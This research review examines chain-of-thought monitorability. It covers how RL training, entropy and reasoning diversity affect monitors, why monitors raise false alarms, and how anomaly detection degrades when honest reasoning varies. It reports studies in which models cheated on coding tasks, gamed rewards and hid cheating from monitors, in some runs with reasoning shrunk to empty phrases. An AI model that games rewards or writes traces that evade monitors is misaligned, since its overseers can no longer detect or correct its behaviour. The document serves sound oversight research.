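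Instruction following seems to have mattered more than the number of subjects. The early and late gains add up to 0.17 for mathematics, code and science together, only slightly more than the 0.15 for code alone. With instruction following included, the total was 0.24. The highest peaks came from models that finished with 600 steps of instruction following only, although those runs lasted 1,200 steps and so had longer to reach a high score. Instruction following alone was not enough for the 1.5B model, which peaked at 0.388 and lost much of its ability on other tasks.

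One plausible reason is that instruction-following tasks train a model to attend to every requirement in its prompt. Since the prompt also contains the hint, a model trained this way may be more likely to mention it, which is what the monitor looks for.

Data diversity has also helped with models that work with images and text. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), training on augmented data kept the reasoning more faithful on some tests with misleading captions. But faithfulness generally declined as reinforcement learning went on, even with the augmented data, so the early improvement that Xiong and colleagues saw is not a reliable effect of RLVR.

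### Why the correlation is weak evidence

Entropy and monitorability both changed during training, and this alone could make them correlate. Entropy usually falls fastest in the early steps, which is also when the monitorability scores rose most. A more convincing comparison would use models at the same stage of training with the same accuracy but different entropy.

Results from later in training give some reason to doubt that narrower reasoning makes models easier to monitor. RLVR often keeps narrowing a model's correct traces after its accuracy has levelled off. If this narrowing raised monitorability scores, they should have kept rising during mathematics training, but they fell by 0.04 from their early peak.

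Response entropy is also a poor measure of path diversity because it averages over every token, while the choice of strategy may depend on only a few. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, a single choice between three equally likely methods adds ln 3 / 1,000, or about 0.001, to the average. If the model is also equally likely to write "so" or "therefore" at 100 points, those choices add about 0.069, over 60 times as much. The model could lose two of its three methods with almost no effect on the average.

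Token entropy and answer diversity can move in opposite directions. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) examined ProRL, a model trained from the same 1.5B model that Xiong and colleagues used. Its average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers, over 32 attempts per question, fell from 1.30 to 0.66. They also compared two 7B models with the same starting point, and the one with lower token entropy had more varied answers. Neither token entropy nor answer diversity is the same as the diversity of reasoning paths, but these results show that token entropy is a poor guide to other kinds of diversity.

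Average token entropy can also hide changes within the text. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training run in which the average fell while highly uncertain tokens, though still rare, became more common. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that RLVR mostly affects tokens that were already uncertain and tends to make them more so. If those tokens include the points where a model picks a method, the model could choose from a wider range of methods even as its average entropy falls.

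The tests may also reward reliance on the prompt. Xiong and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. Scores rose when the reasoning and the answer attended more to the prompt, and often fell when the answer attended more to the reasoning. The researchers warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability, in which a trace mentions the hint but does little to determine the answer. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) raise a similar objection to hint tests in general, that a monitor can succeed by matching the hint in the prompt with its mention in the trace.

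Xiong and colleagues checked for this by changing the conclusion at the end of a trace and seeing whether the final answer changed with it. For the 4B model, this measure correlated strongly with g-mean² on most tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect more than attention to the prompt. The two measures agreed less consistently for the 1.5B model, particularly on general-knowledge tasks. These include MedQA, the source of the −0.82 correlation, so the most striking entropy result has some of the weakest support from this check.

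The score adds some uncertainty because it leaves out any problem where the hint did not make a checkpoint more likely to give the hinted answer. Two checkpoints can therefore be scored on different problems, and a model that learns to resist most hints is scored only on the problems where hints still work.

Differences between training runs may also be large compared with the effects. Yan and Hewitt trained each model three times with different random seeds, and for one model on coding, the average g-mean² and the spread across runs were both 0.27. In *Why2Speak* (2026), measures of faithfulness varied more between repeated runs with the same reward than between different rewards. A drop from 0.36 to 0.29 is therefore hard to interpret without repeated runs, and even the larger gap between easy and hard problems needs replication.

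### When narrow reasoning leaves nothing to monitor

Yan and Hewitt also found cases where the monitor failed because reasoning became narrow. They trained pairs of models, one with a correct reward and one with a faulty reward that favoured a different behaviour from the one the prompt asked for. In the coding task, the faulty reward went to programs that passed some tests but failed others. The prompts contained no hints for the monitor to match.

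Across three models and three tasks, the monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating responses. Some traces discussed the stated task while the output did something else. In some coding runs, two models' reasoning shrank to short phrases such as "Output code". The monitor did better in runs where the traces stayed long and included a draft of the program, because it could check the draft for errors. A more capable monitor raised the average score by only about 0.1, since it could not recover information missing from the trace.

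Varied text can be just as empty. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a failure they call template collapse, in which a model's reasoning varies from one attempt to the next but would fit almost any problem. They separate the two properties with a standard identity:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

where X is the prompt and Z is the reasoning. H(Z | X) is the variety among traces for one prompt, and I(X; Z), the mutual information, is how much a trace reveals about which prompt it came from. To estimate I(X; Z), they test how well the model's own probabilities match each trace to its prompt in a batch of 64. Under complete collapse, the match is correct only 1 time in 64. This kind of measure had a correlation of up to 0.39 with final task performance, while entropy had a weak negative one.

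Penalties meant to preserve variety can contribute to the problem. Wang and colleagues found that KL and entropy terms affect training about equally on every prompt, while the effect of the task reward weakens when all attempts at a prompt earn similar rewards. The penalties then dominate, and the model's reasoning can stay varied while depending less on the prompt. An entropy bonus could therefore leave a monitor with many different traces that each contain little information.

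Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. Let Y be the property that the monitor is looking for, such as whether a program cheats. They define the uplift δ as the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the trace, minus the accuracy of the best one that reads only the prompt. They prove that

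0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

so a trace can help only if it carries information about Y that the prompt does not. If it carries 0.005 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), it can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

The same information can be written as a difference between two kinds of variety:

I(Y; Z | X) = H(Z | X) − H(Z | X, Y)

The first term is the variety among all traces for a prompt. The second is the variety that remains among traces with the same value of Y, such as the honest ones. If a model writes the same trace every time, both terms are zero and reading the trace adds no information about Y. Suppose instead that the model copies the handshake answer from a file in half its runs and says so, and honestly works it out by halving the total in the rest. The trace then fully determines Y. If the honest runs start to use three methods instead of one, both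 terms rise by the same amount, so their difference does not change.

For an ideal monitor, then, variety among honest traces is harmless as long as cheating traces remain distinguishable from them. Real monitors make additional errors, which Anwar and colleagues divide into an information gap, where the monitor wrongly predicts what a trace will lead to, and an elicitation error, where it wrongly evaluates the behaviour itself. Path diversity could widen the information gap if a weaker monitor cannot follow unfamiliar paths. The correlation with response entropy does not show whether this happens.

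### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a model for path diversity and then scored a monitor on its traces. The nearest is the training method in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, which compares each trace with the others for the same prompt. Leaving out an adjustment for length, the reward is

log(probability of the output given its own trace) − log(average probability of that output given each trace in the group)

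Suppose half the traces lead to an honest program and half to a cheating one, and each trace gives its own kind of output a probability of 0.9 and the other kind 0.1. The reward is log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59. It would be zero if all the traces were the same, or if they were three different solutions to the handshake problem that all made the answer 45 equally likely. The method therefore rewards only differences that help predict the output.

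The researchers applied it to a 7B model that had learned to cheat on coding problems and hide this from a monitor. Only one of the two versions of the training penalized the model for changing which outputs follow from a given trace, which discourages it from inventing a private code. The last column is the unadjusted g-mean², calculated from the averages.

| Model | Cheats | Solves the problem properly | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | g-mean² |
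|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| With the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |
| Without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |

A model trained only to write traces about as long as those of the version with the penalty reached a detection rate of just 3.9%, so the improvement did not come from length. The version without the penalty had the higher g-mean² despite five times as many false alarms, and it solved far fewer problems properly. The lower false-alarm rate of the version with the penalty cannot be attributed to diversity, because the penalty does not control which traces the model writes and the researchers did not count strategies.

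A direct test would need models that differ in their number of strategies but match in accuracy, response length and amount of training. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for controlling entropy during training, which would allow a cleaner test of the entropy result but would not guarantee more strategies. Diversity bonuses can change response length, which itself affects monitoring. When Hu and colleagues gave their bonus for wrong answers as well as correct ones, responses became far longer. Rewarding strategies directly is also difficult, because the models that Lee and colleagues trained this way learned to exploit the judge.

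*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) shows that a common KL-based measure of whether a model bypasses its reasoning becomes unstable when the model's answers are nearly deterministic. A model that reasons narrowly could therefore get a misleading result just because its answers vary so little.

A first test may not require any training. Lee and colleagues were able to prompt a model to solve the same problem by different approaches. A researcher could give those traces to a monitor, along with traces that copy a leaked answer, and compare false-alarm and detection rates across approaches. This would show whether the monitor handles some honest approaches worse than others, but not whether training for diversity changes how openly a model reasons.

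## Do monitors raise false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless reasoning?

They can, but how often depends heavily on the monitor. In published tests, single-trace monitors wrongly flagged from 2% to over 90% of sound reasoning. None of these tests sorted the harmless traces by solution method, so the effect of an unfamiliar method has to be inferred from results on difficulty, subject and style.

### Why strangeness need not matter

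A prompted monitor scores a trace against written instructions, not by how much it differs from a set of normal traces, so an unusual but honest trace can get as low a suspicion score as a routine one.

Whether a monitor flags unfamiliar but harmless reasoning depends a lot on its instructions. *Back to Basics* (2026) instructs its monitor to score suspicious behaviour rather than task quality, and to treat the score as roughly the probability that the agent behaved inappropriately. Under these instructions, a crash, a failed test or an incomplete program is not suspicious by itself. An agent that tries an unusual method and fails should therefore get a low score, though a failed attempt at something unauthorised can still get a high one.

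*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) shows that a monitor's performance can depend heavily on what it is asked to judge. One test covers prompt injection, where an email or other outside text contains malicious instructions for the agent. In the harmful runs the agent obeyed, and in the harmless ones it read the same kind of instruction and refused. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation had an AUC of 0.52, while those that judged the agent's actions reached 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a random harmful run scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.) These monitors read the agent's messages and actions, not only its reasoning, but a similar problem could arise when an agent mentions an answer file in its reasoning and decides not to open it.

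### When the monitor cannot follow the method

A monitor that cannot check an argument may flag it anyway. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked eight language models to find errors in 237 solutions to very hard physics questions. Three frontier models had written the solutions, and any errors were their own. The table shows how the eight models did as monitors without seeing the correct answers.

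| Monitor | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.2% | 92.2% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 62.0% | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.3% | 26.4% | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.8% | 45.7% | 0.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 16.3% | 0.36 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 10.1% | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 17.8% | 0.63 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 3.9% | 0.70 |

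The monitors all read the same solutions, so the differences in their results come from the monitors themselves. The two Qwen models did about as well as chance. Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3 raised fewer false alarms but missed more than half of the flawed solutions. Only the two strongest monitors combined a high detection rate with a fairly low false-alarm rate.

The monitors were looking for mistakes, though, and a monitor that cannot verify a step has less reason to infer bad intent than to infer a mistake. False alarms are also hard to identify here, because two separate labelling processes, one by physicists and one by AI models, agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79.3% of the time. In a pilot study, exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement among the human annotators.

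A solution can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained an error in the reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that such errors are common even in grade-school mathematics, and more common on harder problems. Counting every flag on a correct answer as a false alarm will therefore overstate the false-alarm rate.

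### When an unusual step looks like a shortcut

Suppose a model solves the handshake problem by counting sides and diagonals, but does not explain how it got 35 diagonals. A monitor that can apply the formula for diagonals can supply the missing step, but one that can't may treat the omission as a sign that the model worked backwards from a copied answer.

Yeadon and colleagues found that monitors readily report faults in sound reasoning when given a reason to expect them. They took 50 sound solutions and told seven of the monitors that a different, incorrect answer was correct. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor marked an intermediate step as wrong, although the reasoning had not changed. The experiment tested false answers rather than unfamiliar methods, but a monitor that treats a method as suspicious might also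 report faults that aren't there.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, offer a way to measure such gaps. A language model rates each trace from 0 to 4 on two properties:

- Legibility is whether a person who speaks the language of the prompt can follow the reasoning.
- Coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the answer.

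The diagonals solution would be legible but might lose points for coverage. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rating model's ability affects which steps it rates as necessary in a trace. A stronger rater may allow a skipped step that a weaker one marks as missing.

Neither score penalises wrong turns or confused reasoning if a reader can follow them. However, a complete German solution to an English question gets 4 for coverage and 0 for legibility, because the researchers think a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language as an anomaly. They accept that this rule may be wrong for tasks such as translation.

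On difficult questions that the models answered correctly, five models from 2025 averaged 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum legibility score and 95.3% to 99.4% of the maximum coverage score. Most of their reasoning was therefore readable, whatever methods they used. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switched to Chinese, and some other traces lost points for being repetitive or convoluted. These scores do not measure false alarms, and newer models may be harder to read.

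*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tests legibility more directly. A weaker model receives longer and longer opening portions of a trace and tries to finish the problem from each one. Its average accuracy is the trace's transfer utility. The paper reports evidence that transfer utility predicts how well a weak monitor can verify reasoning in mathematics and logic. The link was weaker for traces that relied on facts more than on procedure.

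Across 12 models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower transfer utility. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked 11th for transfer utility. QwQ-32B backtracked the most but ranked fourth, so changes of strategy within a trace did not necessarily make it less useful. A weak monitor may have more trouble with missing steps than with an unusual number of approaches.

### When training was too narrow

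*Beyond Content Safety* (2026) measures false alarms on two collections of correct reasoning. ProcessBench consists of mathematics, while BIG-Bench Mistake includes logic puzzles as well as arithmetic. One of the monitors, Qwen2.5-PRM, is a process reward model, a model trained to score individual reasoning steps, and its training was mostly in mathematics. It wrongly flagged 3.6% of the ProcessBench traces and 41.1% of the BIG-Bench Mistake traces. A prompted monitor based on Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged 2.1% and 5.8%, respectively.

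The second collection may be harder, since both monitors did worse on it. But the false-alarm rate rose about elevenfold for the mathematics-trained monitor and less than threefold for the prompted one. This fits the idea that narrow training leads monitors to mistake unfamiliar reasoning for faulty reasoning.

Another monitor in the comparison, SelfCheck, writes its own version of each step and compares it with the original. It flagged 59.1% of the correct traces in ProcessBench and 53.5% of those in BIG-Bench Mistake. This design could be especially prone to false alarms when reasoning paths are diverse, because a valid step may differ from the one SelfCheck writes.

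The Gemini monitor's prompt includes an instruction not to treat guesses, hypotheses or self-questioning as errors. This should reduce false alarms on exploratory reasoning, but the experiments do not isolate its effect. The monitor also checks every step, so it has more chances to make a mistake on a longer solution. If it wrongly flagged 1% of sound steps, independently of one another, it would flag about 10% of sound ten-step solutions and 39% of sound fifty-step ones.

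### Can a monitor tell valid methods apart?

*OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of whether monitors recognise different routes to an answer. OwlSight is a monitor with 4 billion parameters. Its user tells it what to look for in a short text called a Factor, which also defines when that counts as "Applied" or "Not Applied". The researchers trained the monitor on 17,812 queries in 11 categories, including privacy leaks, sabotage and the use of a particular solution method.

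For the test, Yan and colleagues kept a trace fixed and changed only the method named in the Factor. In one physics problem, the model finds a velocity by transforming energy and momentum between two frames of reference. The correct verdict is "Applied" when the Factor names that method and "Not Applied" when it names one based on the Doppler effect, even though the model's answer is right.

In 94.0% of 266 such pairs (95% confidence interval 86.3% to 99.3%), OwlSight scored the method actually used higher than the alternative. The average score was 0.68 for the method used and 0.06 for the alternative. OwlSight therefore responded to the method, not just the subject or final answer.

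Ranking two methods is easier than making a yes-or-no judgment about one. With a fixed threshold, OwlSight's g-mean² for recognising methods was 0.66. If its two error rates were equal, each would be about 19%. Four prompted models scored between 0.31 and 0.66 on the same task, so a good general-purpose model could match OwlSight without special training.

A monitor may also correctly distinguish one method from another, such as halving from counting diagonals, but fail to notice that the model copied its answer. On reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its work is graded, OwlSight scored only 0.18 when the Factor described a specific exploit and 0.41 when the description was more general.

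Unfamiliar writing styles had mixed effects. On traces from two models that were absent from its training, OwlSight scored 0.63 and 0.64 for recognising methods, close to the original 0.66. But its score for judging whether one of those models followed instructions was 0.15, against 0.39 in the main test. Rewording traces to make the relevant cues less explicit lowered OwlSight's score for detecting sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion or pressure) from 0.75 to 0.34. These scores do not show whether misses or false alarms increased.

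### Evidence that untrained monitors miss more than they invent

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *TrajAD* that untrained monitors tend to treat an agent's actions as valid. The researchers took normal runs by AI agents, inserted a fault into a copy of each, and had a language model continue from there. The resulting anomalies include failed tasks, wasted steps and agents that carry on when they should stop.

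Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of anomalies detected. Without training, Qwen3-4B had a precision of 79.07% and a recall of 68.97%. Phi-3-Mini's recall was only 28.46%.

This points to misses more than false alarms, but the false alarms were not negligible. Half of the test runs were normal, so Qwen3-4B's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 18% of them. For Phi-3-Mini, the estimate is about 14%. (Both are rough, because the overall scores that Liu and colleagues report are lower than these figures would give.)

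Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's precision to 82.90% and its recall to 82.49%. To test whether these skills transfer to unfamiliar tasks, the researchers trained another version without any tasks that involve acting in a physical or simulated environment. On those tasks, this version had a Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall across normal and anomalous runs, of 83.1%, compared with 70.9% for the untrained model and 83.8% for a version trained on all the task types. The ability to locate the faulty step transferred less well. This version scored 38.3%, compared with 52.5% for the fully trained version.

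However, a new type of task differs from a new way to solve a familiar one. TrajAD also treats a run as anomalous if a shorter one would achieve the same result. By that standard, counting sides and diagonals could be an anomaly because halving is quicker. A monitor trained on this definition might do well on the benchmark and still flag harmless solutions that take longer than necessary.

### How a small increase becomes thousands of alarms

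Real misbehaviour may be much rarer than it is in these test sets. If a share p of traces misbehave, the fraction of alarms that are real is

p × detection rate / [p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate]

Suppose 1,000 out of a million traces contain misbehavior and the monitor catches 75%, or 750. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless traces, so about 7% of its alarms are real. At 2%, it flags 19,980 harmless traces, and only 3.6% of its alarms are real. The g-mean² barely changes, from 0.743 to 0.735, while the number of flagged traces to review nearly doubles.

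A small minority of unfamiliar traces could cause this. In an invented example, a monitor flags 1% of familiar harmless traces and 21% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of harmless traces are unfamiliar, the overall false-alarm rate is 2%, and the unfamiliar traces cause just over half of the false alarms. If training for diversity raised the unfamiliar share to 20%, the false-alarm rate would be 5% and only about 1.5% of alarms would be real. An average over mostly routine traces can therefore hide the false alarms that path diversity adds.

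Pramod and colleagues compare detection rates with the false-alarm rate limited to 10%, so that the comparison doesn't depend on how common misuse is. In this example, that limit would allow up to 99,900 false alarms. So many could lead people to ignore real alarms, a problem known as alert fatigue.

### What could reduce the false alarms

Using a better monitor is the most obvious remedy, and the physics results support it. On the same sound solutions, Qwen3-32B wrongly flagged 62.0% and Claude Fable 5 wrongly flagged 3.9%. Size alone may not help, though, since in the TrajAD experiments an untrained 8-billion-parameter model had almost the same recall as the 4-billion-parameter one and slightly lower precision. The remedy also gets harder to apply as the monitored models improve, because the monitor has to keep up with them.

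Operators can also give the monitor more context. When Yeadon and colleagues supplied the correct final answer, the average false-alarm rate fell from 34.5% to 24.3%. A reference answer does not favour one method over another. But it did not help monitors find errors in solutions that reached the right answer, which would include those that copied it. Reference answers can also mislead monitors, since 16 of the 99 questions that the researchers reviewed closely had a faulty one. Information about what the model is allowed to do, such as whether it may open the answer file, might be more useful for judging intent.

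A third option is to train the monitor on varied harmless traces. OwlSight's training data included harmless traces that are hard to classify, such as ones in which the model used an alternative method or considered a forbidden action and rejected it. Yan and colleagues did not train a version without these traces, so the effect of including them is unknown. Examples of several honest solutions to the same problem could train a monitor not to flag a solution just because it is unfamiliar. But unless the training data also includes cheating traces with plausible derivations, the monitor might learn not to flag those either.

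## Can an anomaly hide among many normal ways of reasoning?

An anomaly can hide among many normal ways of reasoning if the monitor judges a trace only by its distance from normal ones. As honest traces become more varied, a dishonest one has to be further from them to stand out. How much detection suffers depends on how the monitor represents normal traces, and some detectors do better with a broader set of normal examples. Most of the evidence comes from images and ordinary text such as news and reviews, not from chains of thought.

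### How a monitor measures distance

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection on text usually has two stages. An embedding model first converts each text into numbers. A detector is then fitted to the normal texts and scores each new text, x, by how far it departs from them. Three scores are common.

The Mahalanobis distance describes the normal set by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together:

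D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

If each text had only one number, this would be its distance from the mean in standard deviations. With many numbers, a deviation counts for less in directions where normal texts vary a lot.

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from x to its k-th closest normal example, where k is a small number such as 3, so it does not use a mean.

The third score comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses x into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. If the network has learned only from normal texts, it should rebuild them well and rebuild anomalies badly. The score is the reconstruction error:

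error = ‖x − decoder(encoder(x))‖²

*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) tested ten anomaly detectors with 33 kinds of text embedding. The quality of the embedding strongly affected detection, but neural-network detectors did no better than simple ones such as nearest neighbours. *TAD-Bench* (2025) likewise found nearest-neighbour methods more robust across embeddings and tasks.

The results also depended heavily on the kind of anomaly. With OpenAI's largest embedding model, the average AUC over the ten detectors was between 0.88 and 0.94 when the normal set was a single category of Wikipedia entry and the anomalies came from other categories. It was 0.52, close to chance, when the normal set covered 19 newsgroup topics and the anomalies were "for sale" notices. Variety in the normal set may explain that low score, but the average was also only 0.55 when positive film reviews were normal and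 negative ones anomalous, although that normal set had just one class. Embeddings seem to reflect a text's topic better than its conclusion. A copied answer to the handshake problem is still about handshakes, so it may be hard to detect even if every honest trace uses the same method.

### What wider variety costs

Suppose a detector gives each trace a single score. The scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered at 0 for harmless traces and at 3 for misbehaving ones. The operator sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless traces trigger a false alarm. The model then starts to reason in more varied ways, and the standard deviation of the harmless scores grows to 1.5.

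| Spread of harmless scores | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 1% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 2.33 (unchanged) | 6% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 3.49 (reset) | 1% | 31% |

The operator can either accept six times as many false alarms or lose more than half of the detections. The old threshold has the higher g-mean² (0.70 against 0.31), but where misbehaviour is rare, reviewers may not be able to handle the extra false alarms.

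The example assumes that the distribution of misbehaving traces doesn't change. If its spread also grew to 1.5, the reset threshold would catch 37% of them. If its spread stayed the same, its mean would have to move from 3 to about 4.2 for the threshold to catch the original 75%.

*Are Anomaly Scores Telling the Whole Story?* (2024) describes a test with a similar structure. The detectors learned from fully normal examples, but the test also counted mild anomalies as normal. Performance fell because many detectors gave mild and serious anomalies similarly high scores. It fell less for detectors built on multimodal language models, which process images and text. An operator would face the same problem if a model began to use new honest reasoning paths after the operator collected the reference traces.

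### Why the shape of the variety matters

The overall spread of scores is a poor summary when honest traces form separate groups. Suppose half the honest traces get the answer by halving a double count and score around −4, while the other half add up arrivals and score around +4. Each group has a standard deviation of 1, and a copied answer scores 0.

A detector that fits one bell curve to all the honest traces gets a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 4.1. The copied answer is exactly at the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero and the detector scores it as the most typical trace. An ordinary honest trace at +4 is almost one standard deviation away, so the detector scores it as more suspicious.

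A nearest-neighbour score can detect the copied answer in the gap between the two groups because it uses local distances. With 100 reference traces in each group, the closest one to the copied answer will typically be about 1.3 away, while a trace in the middle of either group will usually have a neighbour within a few hundredths.

That advantage disappears if another honest route fills the gap. If the model also learns to count sides and diagonals, and those traces score around 0, the copied answer has close neighbours and the detector no longer flags it. Extra routes therefore hurt detection most when they resemble the misbehaviour. A route scoring +12 would hardly hurt a nearest-neighbour detector.

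A detector can also use several centres instead of one. *Multi-Normal Prototypes Learning for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2024) compared the two designs on artificial data with three normal groups. Several centres captured all three groups, while a single centre gave high anomaly scores to normal points far from it. But the number of centres was hard to choose, and on two of the real data sets, having too few or too many substantially reduced performance.

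### Masking and swamping

In statistics, masking means that anomalies go undetected because other anomalies have distorted the estimate of what is normal. Swamping means that a test wrongly flags normal points along with a real anomaly.

*Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives an example of masking, in which outliers inflate the standard deviation enough to hide one another. The largest of its 54 numbers is 6.01, which is 3.12 standard deviations above the mean. The threshold in a test for a single outlier is 3.16 at the 5% level, so the test finds nothing. A procedure that allows for several outliers removes the most extreme value, recalculates the mean and standard deviation, and repeats. It identifies 6.01, 5.42 and 5.34 as outliers.

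In *Some Problems Related to the Rejection of Outlying Observations*, Fieller (1976) traces discussion of such cases to a 1936 paper by Pearson and Chandra Sekar. The thesis also identifies the complementary problem and names it swamping. If a sample has one extreme outlier, a test for two outliers may also flag a normal value, because the extreme one makes the pair look extreme.

Variety among normal traces isn't masking in this strict sense, but it has the same arithmetic effect, because a larger estimated spread reduces the score of every anomaly. Strict masking could occur if the reference collection contained unnoticed copied answers. One of Fieller's remedies is to estimate the spread from separate data. For a monitor, that would mean a reference collection of traces that someone has already checked for misbehaviour.

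### Experiments that widen the normal set

Researchers have measured how a more varied normal set affects anomaly detection, mostly with images. In *Sub-clusters of Normal Data for Anomaly Detection*, Lee and Lee (2020) kept five classes of image as the anomalies and increased the number of normal classes from one to five. They compared an existing detector with their own, which learns to tell the normal classes apart and flags images it cannot confidently place in any of them. The table shows the AUC on photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and on handwritten digits (MNIST).

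| Normal classes | Existing detector, photographs | Class-based detector, photographs | Existing detector, digits | Class-based detector, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | – | 0.91 | – |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

The existing detector fell almost to chance on the photographs, while the class-based one held up. But variety may not explain the whole decline, because some of the added normal classes closely resembled the anomalies. The five normal classes included cars, cats and deer, and the anomalies included trucks, dogs and horses.

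A larger test gave a similar result. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, trained image classifiers on between 50 and 1,000 classes and treated low confidence in the most likely class as a sign of an anomaly. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detection rate fell from about 83% with 50 classes to 23% with 1,000. Each class had 700 training images, so the larger sets were not short of examples. However, this detector relies on the classifier's confidence, which may fall simply because there are more classes to choose between.

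Huang and Li then sorted the 1,000 classes into eight broad groups, such as animals and plants, and added a "none of these" option to each group. An image counts as an anomaly if the model picks that option in every group. This raised the detection rate to 60%. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance caught only 18% overall, but on images of textures it caught 48%, compared with 40% for the grouped method.

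Simulations in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) avoid some of the complications of real images. Detection still got worse as the number of normal classes rose from 10 to 100, but less so when the anomalies were very far from every normal class. Gross misbehaviour might therefore remain easy to detect however varied the honest traces are.

Autoencoders have another weakness, which *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022) calls the "identical shortcut". The network learns to copy whatever it receives, so it rebuilds anomalies well too. More complex normal data make the problem worse, since a network trained to rebuild many kinds of input may learn to rebuild new kinds too. *Feature Purified Transformer With Cross-level Feature Guiding Decoder* (2024) reports that anomalies were more likely to fall inside the fitted normal region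 when a detector covered many classes than when it covered one. The average increase was 2.5% to 4.1% on three image collections, so the effect need not be large.

Testing each class separately can hide some of the performance lost when one detector covers many normal classes. *Absolute-Unified Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Class-Agnostic Distribution Alignment* (2024) notes that earlier multi-class studies tested this way. Performance dropped noticeably when the test mixed all the classes. A monitor usually has one threshold for everything it reads, so the mixed test is more realistic.

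### When a broader normal set helps

In *Anomaly Detection by Recombining Gated Unsupervised Experts* (2020), the ARGUE detector improved when the normal data included more classes. ARGUE combines several expert networks and uses information about which normal class each training example belongs to. With the letters N to Z as anomalies, its AUC rose from 0.46 with one normal class to 0.77 with eight, while other detectors stayed near their initial performance despite the extra data. *Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2024) also describes a class-aware detector that did better with many normal classes than with one.

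Lee and Lee's explanation is that a detector has to learn features that distinguish one normal class from another when it sorts the normal set, and these features may also distinguish normal examples from anomalies. They tested this by dividing a fixed set of normal images, all photographs of cars, into more and more labelled groups. The AUC rose from 0.58 with two groups to 0.71 with ten. The AUC also varied with how broad the categories were, ranging from 0.71 to 0.79 for four groups of mammals.

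For reasoning traces, this suggests that an operator should label the reference collection by strategy, so that the detector could compare a trace that halves with other traces that halve. But the features that distinguish halving from adding up arrivals may not help the detector tell calculation from copying. The labels would also have to come from a judge that the model has not been trained against.

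A detector may not need labels that distinguish the different kinds of normal data. *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (2020) treated all but one class of an image collection as normal, without telling the detector which class each image belonged to. A simple nearest-neighbour score clearly outperformed a neural network trained to recognise normal images. According to the paper, this happened because the network was trained on such varied data that it also worked well on the class it was supposed to reject.

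### A detector that also reads the task

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, applied anomaly detection to AI agents' lists of actions, such as checking roaming charges and then upgrading a phone, rather than to chains of thought. Like Liu and colleagues in TrajAD, Advani created anomalies by corrupting normal runs. GPT-5 inserted one to three steps that were plausible in form but wrong for the task.

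Advani first tried the standard approach, which averages the embeddings of all the steps in a trace and looks for outliers. Averaging dilutes a bad step. If one step in ten is 10 units from normal and the rest are ordinary, the average moves by only 1 unit. A single remark about an answer file in a long trace could be missed for the same reason.

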